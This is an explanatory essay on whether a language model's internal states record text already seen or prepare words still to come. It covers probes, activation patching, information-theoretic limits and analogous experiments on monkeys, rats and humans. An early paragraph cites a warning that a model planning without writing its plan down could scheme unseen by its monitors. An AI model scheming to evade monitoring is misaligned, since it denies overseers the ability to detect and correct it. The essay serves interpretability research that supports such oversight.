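# How to tell whether a model's internal state records what it has seen or prepares what it will say

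## Why a state that predicts the future may only record the past

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, and an observer can often use those numbers to guess words the model will write several steps later. The numbers may contain a plan that the model is following, or they may only record the text so far, which may itself make the coming words easy to guess.

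The difference between recording the past and preparing future output matters to people who supervise AI systems. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting its monitors. But a supervisor who treated every future word readable from a model's state as a plan would also see plans in a program that counts by twos, where the current number is enough to predict the later ones.

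### How a transformer writes a line of verse

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, with every layer adjusting every list. A hidden state is the list at one position in the text after a given layer. The largest model trained in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) is small by current standards, but it still has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers each.

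Attention passes information between positions. From each hidden state, the model computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of earlier positions and passes that position a weighted average of their values, with the most weight on the best matches. Because attention runs only backwards, the hidden state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes in its problem statement.

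The model turns the top layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. The model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." At the line break, it only needs to find the next word, "and". It doesn't have to choose "night", the eighth word of the line, that early. After "end the", it can still attend to "fright", retrieve its sound, and use that to help find a word that rhymes and fits. Another model could choose "night" at the line break, build the line towards it, and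 produce the same couplet.

The architecture allows the same hidden state to both record the past and prepare future output. Monea and colleagues stress that each hidden state helps to predict the next token and also supplies the keys and values that all later positions attend to.

### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to answer one question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first layer of a translation model carries information about the language of the input. The researcher feeds the model many sentences, saves the layer's activity for each, and labels each sentence as English or French. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the language from the saved activity, adjusting the probe's weights after every error. If the errors become rare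 enough, the activity carries the information.

Probes for future words are trained the same way, except that the labels are words the model wrote later. Ma and Rui's probes have the form softmax(Wh + b). The probe multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights W, adds a constant b for each candidate word, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The language model itself never uses W or b. A successful probe therefore shows that some simple rule can predict the word from the hidden state, but it does not show whether the model applies any such rule.

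Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects what the model writes. The researcher runs the model on the "fright" couplet and on another couplet whose first line ends in a different sound, such as "fear". The researcher then repeats the "fright" run, replacing one hidden state, at one layer and one position, with the corresponding state from the "fear" run. If the second line now tends to end in "near" or "here", something in that hidden state influences the rhyme. If the line still ends in "night", the replaced state had no detectable influence, regardless of what a probe could decode from it.

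Steering also changes the hidden state, but it does so by adding a direction or turning a single feature up or down, rather than copying in a whole state from another run. A direction is a fixed list of numbers that stands for something recognisable, such as words ending in "-ight". A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activity that responds to one such thing. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, set features to zero to see which abilities suffer, and to five times their usual strength to see whether a failing model recovers.

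### One sound, two codes

Suppose that a probe at the line break after "fright" outputs "-ight". This is correct for both the word the model has just read and the word it will write at the end of the next line, because the two rhyme. Even perfect accuracy on such couplets therefore can't show whether the hidden state holds information about the earlier word or the later one.

Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity decades earlier, and their terms also apply to models. In the 1970s they found cells in the monkey's prefrontal cortex that stayed active while the animal waited to respond to a cue it could no longer see. Researchers soon questioned whether this activity represented the cue or the planned action, according to *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats*. Activity is a retrospective code if it varies with what the animal or model has seen, whatever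 it does next, and a prospective code if it varies with what it is about to do or write, whatever input led there. *Prospective Coding by Spiking Neurons* (Brea, Gaál and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a task in which picture A1 always precedes picture B1, and A2 always precedes B2. An animal can respond correctly after the delay either by remembering A1 or by anticipating B1. In the case of "fright" and "night", "fright" corresponds to A1 and "night" to B1.

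A single feature can be ambiguous in the same way. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes one in Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, that becomes active on words rhyming with "night". In a couplet, it responds to the last word of the first line and to the line break that follows, but not to the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. This pattern suggests preparation, but it could also come from a memory of the first line's rhyme that the model drops after using it.

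To separate retrospective from prospective codes, a researcher must vary the past and the future independently, which experimenters call a dissociation. In the couplet example, the researcher could ask a model that has read "fright" for a second line that does not rhyme. The model might then end that line with "morning". Activity at the line break is retrospective if it still tracks "-ight" and prospective if it tracks "morning". The same hidden state may contain both, in different parts.

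Hanna and Ameisen give an even simpler example, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the hidden state at the 6, a probe can learn to predict the number four steps later, which is always 14. The model needs only the latest number and the rule of adding two, and it can do each addition at the step that requires it. The probe has learned from many examples to map a state containing 6 to 14, so the added eight is in the probe's weights. Because each number is always followed four steps later by the same number, the probe would be perfectly accurate whether the state stored the current number or the future one.

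Couplets constrain the next word less than counting does, because a line ending in "fright" can be followed by one ending in "light", "sight" or "tonight" as well as "night". A probe that predicts the exact word may have detected a choice and not merely a rhyme sound. But if a model ends most lines after "fright" with "night", the probe can learn to predict "night" from a record of "fright", just as it learned to add eight.

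### Prediction, intention and plan

The psychology paper *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2016) distinguishes four kinds of thinking about the future that people conflate in everyday speech. Simulation is constructing a detailed picture of a possible future, prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is, intention is setting a goal, and planning is identifying and ordering the steps towards it.

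A prediction can be good without helping to cause what it predicts, as when a falling barometer predicts a storm. An intention, however, has to help bring about what is intended. One account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats it as a kind of representation that guides and controls what it represents. The entry also discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory, in which people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them and reason about how to carry them out.

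These terms are functional when applied to a language model. Saying that a model intends to write "night" means that one of its internal states stands for that word and helps cause the model to write it. This leaves open whether the model feels or experiences anything, and *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the same point about computations that represent future consequences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention formally for AI agents and shows that it can be inferred from behaviour alone. Behaviour is less help with the couplet, because a model that plans and a model that improvises write the same words.

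Prediction and intention are nearly the same for a language model's next token, because the program chooses that token using the model's own probabilities. They can differ for later words. An observer may be able to predict "night" from the hidden state at the line break even though that state plays no part in producing the word.

Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation as a plan only if it has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the later word, which they call forward planning, and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word, which they call backward planning. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin". But "is" would follow "Texas" anyway, so the early representation has not shaped the words in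 between. In the couplet, a plan for "night" should affect the middle of the line, for instance by bringing in "dawn".

### Nothing in the state that the text lacks

Information theory rules out detecting a plan by finding something in the hidden state that the text does not contain. Let P be the text up to position t, including anything the model has already written, let h be a hidden state at that position, and let F be the text that follows. The mutual information I(h; F) measures, in bits, how much knowing h reduces an observer's uncertainty about F. The conditional mutual information I(h; F | P) measures the same reduction for an observer who already knows P.

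With the model's weights fixed, P determines h completely. Anybody who has the text can run the model and compute the state, so being told h adds nothing:

I(h; F | P) = 0

A second result follows in two steps. The information that P and h jointly give about F equals I(P; F) + I(h; F | P), which is just I(P; F), because the last term is zero. The same joint information also equals I(h; F) + I(P; F | h), and neither term can be negative. Therefore

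I(h; F) ≤ I(P; F)

A hidden state can contain no more information about the coming text than the text so far does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can lose information but not add any. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this theorem to BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and proved that its internal representations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself.

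To illustrate the bound with invented numbers, suppose that first lines end in one of four equally common rhyme sounds, and that each sound allows eight equally common closing words. Without the first line, there are 32 possible closing words, or 5 bits of uncertainty. The word "fright" fixes the sound, which removes 2 bits. If random draws during sampling decide among the eight "-ight" words, no hidden state at the line break can hold the other 3 bits, because those draws haven't happened yet. Brea and colleagues make a similar point about nerve cells, which can learn the expected win in a lottery but not the outcome of a single draw. If the model decodes greedily, the whole first line determines the closing word, and the hidden state may carry all 5 bits. A probe that recovers them does better than a guess from the rhyme sound, but everything it recovers was already determined by the first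 line.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states at the last position. Exceptions include giving two tokens identical embeddings or rounding the numbers coarsely, but there were no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The last hidden state therefore identifies the entire prompt, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

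The proof covers randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones. If an untrained network that cannot rhyme is given the first line, its last hidden state contains exactly as much information about the coming "night" as the last hidden state of the trained model that will write the word. The amount of information a state contains about the future therefore cannot be evidence of planning.

All of this is consistent with models planning. A plan that a model forms after reading "fright" also comes from the text it has read, so it satisfies both formulas just as a mere memory of that text does. Sion concludes that, in practice, research should study how a model represents, organises and uses information already in the input.

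### What is left to ask

Even if the amount of information in a state cannot show whether it records the past or prepares the output, the form of that information might. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, observe that an encrypted document and its plain version contain the same information about their topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain one. They work with a measure of usable information, which counts only what a chosen family V of simple functions can extract. The uncertainty that remains about F given h is then the lowest average error, in bits, that any function in V can achieve. The data-processing inequality does not hold for this measure. Although I(h; F | P) is always zero, its usable counterpart can be well above zero, because the model may have computed something from the text that no function in V could compute.

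Pimentel and colleagues took the inequality as a reason to doubt that probing representations for linguistic properties is well founded. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the goal of probing was never to measure total information. Their reply seems right for the present question. In the couplet, the token "fright" reaches the model as a vocabulary entry that doesn't include its pronunciation. If a simple probe can read the sound "-ight" at the line break, the model has computed or retrieved how the word sounds. That is a finding about the model, but it doesn't settle whether the sound belongs to the word already read or to the word to come.

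Later computation may not use the information that a state carries. Ma and Rui note that a line break which attends strongly to the rhyme word will take in its sound, whether or not any later step uses that copy. Their patching experiments found little or no use of it in all but one of the models they tested. Patching can reveal an unused copy, but it is less able to distinguish a plan from a memory that the model uses. For example, replacing the hidden state at "fright" with one from "fear" may well make the second line end in "near", whether the model planned that ending or only looked back for the sound when it reached the end of the line. This effect shows that the state matters to the later word. A researcher also needs a dissociation to call the state prospective, and evidence that it shaped the words in between to call it a plan.

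The remaining question is why training put the information there. Training penalizes a model at each position for a poor guess at the next token. The hidden state at the line break is used to guess "and", but through attention it also affects every later guess, so training adjusts it to improve those guesses too. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where a model computes something now that helps only later, from breadcrumbs, where what helps now happens to help later as well. The sound of "fright" helps little in guessing "and", so if the line break stores that sound in a form that later positions use, pre-caching is a plausible explanation. Even then, the model may be storing only a memory of "fright" because it will need a rhyme eight words later, without having chosen "night" yet.

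## How neuroscientists separate memory of a cue from preparation of an action

A monkey waiting to reach for hidden food poses the same problem as a model at the line break. In the delayed-response task, an experimenter puts food in one of two wells while the monkey watches, covers both wells with identical plates, and makes the monkey wait several seconds before choosing. According to Funahashi's *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (2017), Niki found in 1974 that some of the cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that stay active during the wait fire at different rates depending on where the cue appeared. But a cue on the left also called for a response on the left, so the cells could have represented either the position of the cue or the direction of the coming movement.

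### Moving the response away from the cue

Niki and Watanabe separated the location of the cue from the location of the response in a 1976 experiment that Funahashi describes. Their monkeys faced four windows, at the left, right, top and bottom. In two of the tasks, the monkeys pressed whichever window had lit up before the delay. In the third, they had to press the right window if the top one had lit up, and the left window if the bottom one had.

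A cell that fires during the delay after a light at the top may code either the cue or the response. If it codes the cue, it should also fire after a top light in the third task, although the monkey is about to press the right window. If it codes the response, it should not fire during the delay in the third task, because the monkey never presses the top window there. Of the delay activity that differed between positions, 70% varied with the cue and 30% with the response.

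Funahashi (2015), in *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited*, points out two weaknesses in the experiment. Each task used only two cue positions, and nobody controlled where the monkeys looked. A monkey might have kept its eyes on where the light had been, and the direction of gaze alone changes how strongly many cells fire. Later experiments therefore held the monkey's head still and required it to stare at a central point. A cue flashed for half a second at the edge of its view, and after a three-second delay the monkey made a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to the remembered place.

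In 1993, Funahashi, Chafee and Goldman-Rakic, in *Prefrontal neuronal activity in rhesus monkeys performing a delayed anti-saccade task*, recorded from the same cells while monkeys looked towards the remembered cue and while they looked in the opposite direction. Most of the direction-selective activity depended on where the cue had appeared rather than where the monkey was going to look. This experiment also used only left and right, so in 2002 Takeda and Funahashi compared an ordinary task that had eight cue positions with one in which the monkey had to look 90 degrees clockwise from the cue. A cell that fires most after a top cue in the ordinary task should do the same in the rotated task if it encodes the cue. If it encodes the eye movement, it should fire most after a left cue, when the monkey is about to look up. Funahashi reports that 86% of the directional activity matched the direction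 of the cue and 13% matched the direction of the eye movement.

Those percentages classify each cell by its activity over the whole delay, which can hide a change partway through. According to *Neural Evidence for Different Types of Position Coding Strategies* (Purg, Starc and colleagues, 2022), a later study by Takeda and Funahashi found that the activity of the prefrontal population as a whole first followed the cue and then, later in the same trial, followed the coming saccade. An experimenter who looked only at the start or only at the end of the delay would have missed this shift from memory to preparation.

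### Expecting an object other than the one shown

Rainer, Rao and Miller (1999), in *Prospective Coding for Objects in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, taught monkeys to associate objects in pairs. On each trial, the monkey saw one object and, after a delay, a second. It had to release a lever if the second object was the partner of the first. Activity during the delay should resemble activity for the first object if the code is retrospective, and should come to resemble activity for the partner if the code is prospective.

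According to Brea and colleagues' summary of the result, the monkeys seem to have used both codes. Some prefrontal cells fired in response to a particular first object, and their firing then faded. Others fired faster and faster through the delay when a particular second object was due.

However, when A1 always precedes B1, a cell that is active on every A1 trial might represent A1, B1, or the pair. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* describes cells of the last kind in the temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. Their responses to the two members of a pair are correlated while the monkey is still looking at the cue. Timing helps distinguish these possibilities, since a memory of A1 has no obvious reason to grow as B1 approaches. A stronger design would pair two different first objects with the same second object, so that activity common to both kinds of trial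 could not be a record of either first object.

Even a rising signal need not involve any preparation to act. Brea and colleagues simulated a cell that learns to fire ahead of an event through a simple rule, which strengthens a connection when an incoming spike arrives shortly before the cell fires. The cell at first fires only when the event occurs. Inputs that come just before the event grow stronger and make the cell fire a little earlier, which in turn strengthens inputs that come earlier still. After training, the cell's firing rate at time t approaches

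rate(t) = (α/τ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−s/τ_eff) · input(t + s) ds

where input(t + s) is the rate that the event itself would drive s seconds later, α and τ are constants of the learning rule, and τ_eff sets how steeply the cell discounts more distant events. In one simulation, a τ of only 9 milliseconds gave a τ_eff of 600 milliseconds. When the event occurred on only half the trials, the ramp was lower. Such a cell forecasts what the animal is about to see, whether or not the animal intends to do anything about it. A language model blurs this distinction, because each word it writes becomes part of its own input.

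### One corridor, two routes

Maze experiments compare how an animal's past and future routes affect its neural activity by having it pass through the same place on different journeys. Many cells in the hippocampus, a region that supports memory and navigation, fire when a rat is at a particular spot. Some of them, called "splitter cells", fire differently there depending on where the rat came from or where it is going. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews dozens of studies of these cells.

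Neuroscientists can separate memory from preparation by recording cells while a rat runs through a maze shaped like a plus sign. The rat starts in the north or south arm and ends in the east or west arm. While it is still in the south arm, its past is the same whether it will turn east or west, so a cell that fires differently there depending on the coming turn is called a prospective splitter. Once the rat is in the east arm, its destination is the same whether it came from the north or the south, so a cell that fires differently there depending on the starting arm is called a retrospective splitter.

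Studies typically find that 10% to 60% of the place-sensitive cells active on a shared stretch are splitters. One early study found 16% retrospective and 3% prospective splitters, while another found 67% overall. The share is hard to measure partly because a rat about to turn left may already be running differently. In the second study, 94% of the cells active on the stretch appeared to be splitters before the researchers corrected for speed, head direction and sideways position.

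Duvelle and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the same rats ran a plus maze sometimes from memory and sometimes by following a cue. In both versions, about 40% of cells were retrospective splitters and 20% were prospective. When the task changed, more than 80% of the retrospective splitters kept their role, but about half of the prospective ones stopped splitting. A label therefore describes a cell in a particular task, especially when the label is prospective.

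### Laps on which the animal goes wrong

Many maze studies use a simpler layout, in which the animal runs up a central stem and must alternate left and right turns to get a reward. On correct laps, an animal that came from the left always turns right. Its last turn and its next one are therefore as tightly linked as "fright" and "night", or as the numbers of a model that counts by twos. Recordings from correct laps alone, however many there are, can't show which of the two turns the neural activity reflects.

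A wrong turn breaks the usual link between the side the animal came from and the side it goes to next. The table shows how two hypothetical cells would fire on the stem.

| Lap | Came from | Turns | Cell coding "came from the left" | Cell coding "about to turn right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | left | right | fires | fires |
| Correct | right | left | silent | silent |
| Error | left | left | fires | silent |
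| Error | right | right | silent | fires |

Li, Go and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline*. They held each mouse's head still under a microscope while the mouse moved a floating maze around itself. The analysis included only mice with at least three errors of each kind. For each short stretch of the stem, the researchers measured how much a cell's activity differed between laps with the same past and between laps with the same future. They combined the two measures into an index from −1 (purely retrospective) to +1 (purely prospective). The 384 splitter cells from five healthy mice were strongly biased towards the past, and their activity became more prospective only as the mice neared the turn.

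The same study recorded 225 splitter cells from four young mice with a genetic form of Alzheimer's disease. Although these mice alternated as accurately as the healthy ones, their index was 0.13 higher on average, which means that their cells' activity reflected the past less and the future more.

Error trials also have a weakness: the experimenter knows what the animal saw but not what it remembered. Duvelle and colleagues distinguish three ways an animal might go wrong. Its neural activity might represent the past incorrectly, be weak or absent, or represent the past correctly but not influence the choice.

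Mistakes about the past cause the most trouble for this method. Suppose a rat came from the left but remembers coming from the right, and therefore turns left. A cell that holds this mistaken memory will match the turn and not the true past, so the table will classify it as prospective. Something similar happened in one study in the review, in which rats ran in a wheel during a delay. Their neural activity sometimes matched the wrong type of trial, and they then tended to take the wrong arm, as the activity predicted.

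When activity is weak, there is little to classify as memory or preparation. Several maze studies found less splitting on error trials, and the prefrontal cells in Funahashi's account often fell silent during the delay, or stopped firing early, when the monkey was about to make an error. Activity can also be intact but have no effect on the choice. In an experiment from the review by Duvelle and colleagues, a cue late on the stem sometimes showed the rat which arm to take. The rats followed the cue, but their splitter cells kept indicating the other arm until after the decision.

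### A trace of the route or a belief about the task

Suppose a cell's activity in the south arm of the plus maze reliably differs between journeys that will end in the east arm and those that will end in the west. The activity might represent the destination, the route, the turn, or the fact that the east arm currently holds the food. The last of these is a belief about the present state of the world, not a memory of the journey or a prepared movement.

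Two theories of splitter cells differ on this point. In the temporal-context theory, the hippocampus mixes the present location with a fading trace of recent events. In the hidden-state theory, the animal infers a condition it cannot observe, such as "the reward is now on the left", and the hippocampus represents the same place differently under each condition. A fading trace should make hippocampal activity on the two kinds of lap differ most at the foot of the central stem, just after the animal leaves the side arms, and less and less towards the top. A hidden state should make the activity differ equally all the way up, because the state changes only when the animal learns whether it has won a reward.

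Duvelle and colleagues conclude that neither theory explains everything. The splitting fades gradually, which favours temporal context, but it also depends on the task and on training, which favours inference. For instance, studies that used barriers to force animals into each arm during training often found more splitters later, perhaps because the barriers taught the animals that the task had two conditions.

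The review considers a third idea, the successor representation, in which cells forecast the next location from the current one. For a rat that alternates perfectly, the forecast at the stem is

P(left | stem) = 0.5

on every lap, because the rat turns left half the time. Such a forecast cannot distinguish one lap from another. Adding the previous arm gives

P(left | stem, came from the right) = 1

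and the forecast now splits. The future enters only through a record of the past, just as a hidden state can predict a model's text only as well as the text so far allows.

The hidden-state interpretation could also apply to the couplet. Activity at the line break might represent the conclusion that the input text is a rhyming poem and the current sound is "-ight". This activity would persist until the rhyme was complete and would help to predict "night", even if the model had not yet chosen a word.

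Splitting also appears in tasks that do not require it. In one experiment that Duvelle and colleagues discuss, 41% to 44% of cells split on the central stem when rats alternated without a pause, although rats could perform this version without a working hippocampus. Adding a delay made the task depend on the hippocampus, but splitting on the stem nearly disappeared, and 32% of cells split during the delay instead. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may hold the information during the delay and that another area then controls the choice. If so, recording just before the turn would miss the hippocampal activity that the task depends on.

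### Hiding the response until the last moment

An experimenter can also make the movement impossible to prepare. Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, analysed recordings from two monkeys that saw two colours, one above the other. After a delay, a cue indicated which colour to report. After another delay, a colour wheel appeared and the monkey looked at the matching colour. The wheel had a new rotation on every trial, so the monkey could not know where to look until it appeared, and activity that carried the colour through the delays could not be a prepared eye movement.

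It could still be prospective in a more abstract way, by holding the colour that the monkey was going to report. Errors helped here too. Both monkeys sometimes made "swap errors", in which they reported the colour of the wrong item. The researchers estimated that these made up 8% to 19% of one monkey's trials and 4% to 8% of the other's. To find out where the memory went wrong, they modelled the combined activity of the 80 to 181 units they recorded in each session as

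r(u, l) = W_u f(u) + W_l f(l) + noise

Here u is the upper colour and l is the lower. The function f turns a colour into a set of numbers, and the weights W describe how the colour at each position affects the recorded activity. If the monkey saw green above blue but remembered blue above green, the activity should look like r(blue, green).

Before the cue, swap errors were strongly linked to such a mix-up in only 3 of 13 sessions with one monkey and 2 of 10 with the other. After the cue, activity on swap trials looked as though the monkey had selected the wrong colour or misread the cue, and this was clear in 12 of 13 sessions and 9 of 10. So activity mostly followed what the monkeys had seen until the cue appeared and then what they were going to report, and this change did not require them to have a movement ready.

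In human studies with this kind of design, a difference in difficulty can look like an effect of planning. Purg and colleagues discuss an earlier brain-imaging experiment with two conditions. In one, people looked at a remembered spot on an empty screen. In the other, they saw two spots and looked at the new one, so they could not plan the movement in advance. Activity during the delay differed between the conditions, but the first also required a more exact memory. When a follow-up study made the conditions equally difficult, the difference in activity disappeared.

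Purg and colleagues therefore kept the memory task and the type of response constant. People remembered the position of a red disk for about ten seconds, then used a joystick to move a grey disk there. The grey disk started either at the centre of the screen, so that people could plan the movement at once, or at an unpredictable place. The two experiments produced usable data from 23 and 37 people. Motor and premotor areas were more active when the movement was predictable, and parietal areas, towards the back of the brain, were more active when it was not. People seem to prepare the movement in advance if they can, and otherwise rely on the remembered position.

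### Plans that form along with the memory

*Output planning at the input stage in visual working memory* (Boettcher, Gresch and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a memory forms first and a plan develops from it only as the time to act approaches. The study recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people in each of two experiments. Participants first saw a colour cue indicating which bar they would need to reproduce, then two tilted bars, one on each side of the screen. After a delay, they reproduced the cued bar's tilt, using the left hand for a leftward tilt and the right hand for a rightward one. Each tilt appeared equally often on either side, so the bar's position and the hand used varied independently.

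In the recordings, rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second weakened over the visual area opposite the bar, and rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second weakened over the motor area opposite the hand. This motor signal peaked 400 to 800 milliseconds after the bars appeared, whether the delay was two seconds or four. It then built up again, timed to the expected response. In the second experiment, people also had to respond to four squares during the delay, using the same fingers and keys. The motor signal for the planned response appeared before this interruption, disappeared during it and returned afterwards. The stronger the early signal, the faster people began their response several seconds later.

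However, a leftward tilt always went with the left hand, so the motor activity might have been a learned reaction to the tilt. The same bars produced no such activity when people only looked at them, which counts against this explanation. Nasrawi, Boettcher and van Ede (2023), in *Prospection of Potential Actions during Visual Working Memory Starts Early, Is Flexible*, ruled it out more directly with another 25 people. When they changed the response dial's starting position between blocks of trials, reversing which hand could reproduce which tilt, the early activity followed the hand rather than the tilt.

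In other blocks, participants remembered two bars, each with a 50% chance of being tested. Activity for the hand associated with the first bar still appeared soon after that bar. When this activity was stronger, participants responded faster if tested on the first bar and slower if tested on the second. A prospective code can thus represent an action the person may never perform, and it can affect behaviour even when they don't perform it.

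### Both codes in the same tissue

Researchers seldom find an area that encodes only the cue or only the response. According to Funahashi, most activity in the prefrontal cortex during the delay between the two reflects the cue and some reflects the response, while in the parietal cortex and part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, most reflects the response and some reflects the cue. *Parallel signatures of cognitive maturation in primate antisaccade performance and prefrontal activity* reports that many cells in two frontal areas have activity associated with both the cue and the later eye movement.

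Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) plotted each cell's firing against the mouse's past, current and future positions to see which gave the clearest pattern. In eight mice, 959 cells matched a past position best, on average about 16 centimetres back, and 1,465 matched a future one, about 12 centimetres ahead. This is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to separate past from future positions, because a freely moving mouse's recent and upcoming positions lie on one continuous path. The backward-shifted cells also appeared in tetrode recordings, which have much finer time resolution than imaging, so the slowness of imaging is unlikely to explain them.

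Lesions can distinguish two codes in the same brain area. Duvelle and colleagues report that lesions of the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, affected prospective splitters but not retrospective ones. Both codes are in the hippocampus, but they depend on different inputs. In a language model, we should likewise ask whether particular directions or features, at particular positions in the text, are retrospective or prospective, rather than asking this of a whole layer.

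### Which designs carry over to language models

Changing the rule while keeping the cue also works well with language models, as in the request for a second line that does not rhyme. But the model also reads the instruction, so a difference in its hidden state may only record the instruction. Testing every combination of two cues and two rules addresses this. Suppose a prompt contains "hot" or "cold" and asks the model to end a sentence with either the same word or its opposite. The answer is "hot" when the prompt contains "hot" and asks for the same word, or contains "cold" and asks for the opposite. The other two prompts lead to "cold". Neither the cue nor the rule predicts the answer on its own, so activity that tracks the answer across all four prompts can't be a record of the cue alone or the rule alone.

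An experimenter can also adapt the rotated colour wheel to a model by asking a question and listing the lettered answers only at the end, in a random order. Before the list appears, the model may have worked out the answer, but it cannot have prepared the letter. Experimenters can track when a response code first appears more easily in a model than in people, because they can read the model's hidden state at every token and layer.

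Two prompts that begin differently and end with the same sentence are like two routes that share a corridor. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states in a transformer. Activity during practically every shared passage will therefore differ depending on the opening, so finding such a difference is not a discovery in itself. The experimenter needs several openings that lead to the same continuation, to see whether the activity groups them by what came before or by what comes next.

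Researchers cannot apply error-trial analysis directly to a language model. A rat can come from the left on two laps and turn right on one and left on the other, and its brain activity may differ between the laps before it turns. A model that receives the same prompt twice has the same hidden state both times before any sampling. If one sampled line ends in "night" and another in "light", random draws after the line break produced the difference, and the state at the line break is the same for both. Free-choice experiments are hard to adapt for the same reason. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* describes a task in which monkeys choose the direction of an eye movement themselves, so researchers can sort the delay activity by the coming choice. Sorting a model's samples by their final word would put identical states in both groups.

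One substitute is to compare different prompts. The experimenter could collect first lines ending in "-ight" that the model fails to rhyme, then sort the hidden states by the sound the model read and the sound it went on to write, as Li and colleagues sorted laps. But laps repeat the same maze, while these prompts differ in wording, and whatever made the model fail on one of them may also be what makes its hidden state different.

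Another substitute is to compare hidden states after the sampled texts diverge. Once one line begins "and hoped" and another "that kept", the hidden states differ and may predict different endings. But the new words are now part of the model's input, and they may make the ending predictable even if the model has no plan.

Interventions on a model are the closest equivalent to an error trial. An experimenter can keep the text the same, change the hidden state by patching or steering, and see whether the later words change. However, the altered state may be one that no real text would produce. Researchers have had much less opportunity to intervene on splitter cells, because these cells do not form a distinct anatomical or genetic type that an experimenter could target. As Duvelle and colleagues note, the evidence linking the cells to an animal's choices has therefore been correlational so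 far.

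## Comparing activity before and after a word

When people listen to a story, researchers can't freely choose which future follows which past, as they can in a maze, because the words already spoken make some next words much more likely than others. But they can compare a listener's brain activity before and after a word. If the listener expects "ocean" and already represents it, activity just before the word should resemble the activity that hearing it produces.

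### Training at one moment and testing at another

Temporal generalisation makes this comparison systematic. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, set out the method for recordings of brain activity over time. A researcher trains a decoder (neuroscientists' term for a probe) on activity from one moment and tests it on activity from every moment. Repeating this for each training moment fills a grid, with training moments as rows and test moments as columns.

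The diagonal of the grid shows ordinary decoding, in which a decoder is trained and tested on the same moment. Success off the diagonal, where the two moments differ, suggests that the patterns at those moments are partly alike. According to *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events*, if two decoders each work at the moment they were trained on but fail at the other's, this suggests that different populations of neurons are active at the two moments.

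In the earlier task, picture A1 always precedes B1 and A2 always precedes B2. A decoder has to tell the two kinds of trial apart, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracies below are invented.

| What the delay holds | Decoder trained on | Tested on first picture | Tested on delay | Tested on second picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held memory | first picture | 90% | 80% | 50% |
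| | delay | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| | second picture | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Changing code | first picture | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| | delay | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| | second picture | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Pre-activation | first picture | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| | delay | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| | second picture | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The diagonal is the same in all three cases (90%, 80%, 90%), so testing each decoder only at the time it was trained on cannot tell them apart. The pattern during the delay still matches the first picture if a memory is being held, and already matches the second if there is pre-activation. A changing code carries the same information throughout, but its pattern during the delay matches neither picture.

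Real grids are rarely this clean. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, a study of speech sounds, therefore measures how quickly a code changes by comparing how long each decoder stays accurate with how long any decoder can recover the information.

### A delay code unlike either picture

Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, found a changing code in monkeys that had learned to pair three cues with three targets. After each cue, the monkey saw up to three other pictures and then the target, which it had to recognise. The researchers analysed 627 prefrontal cells.

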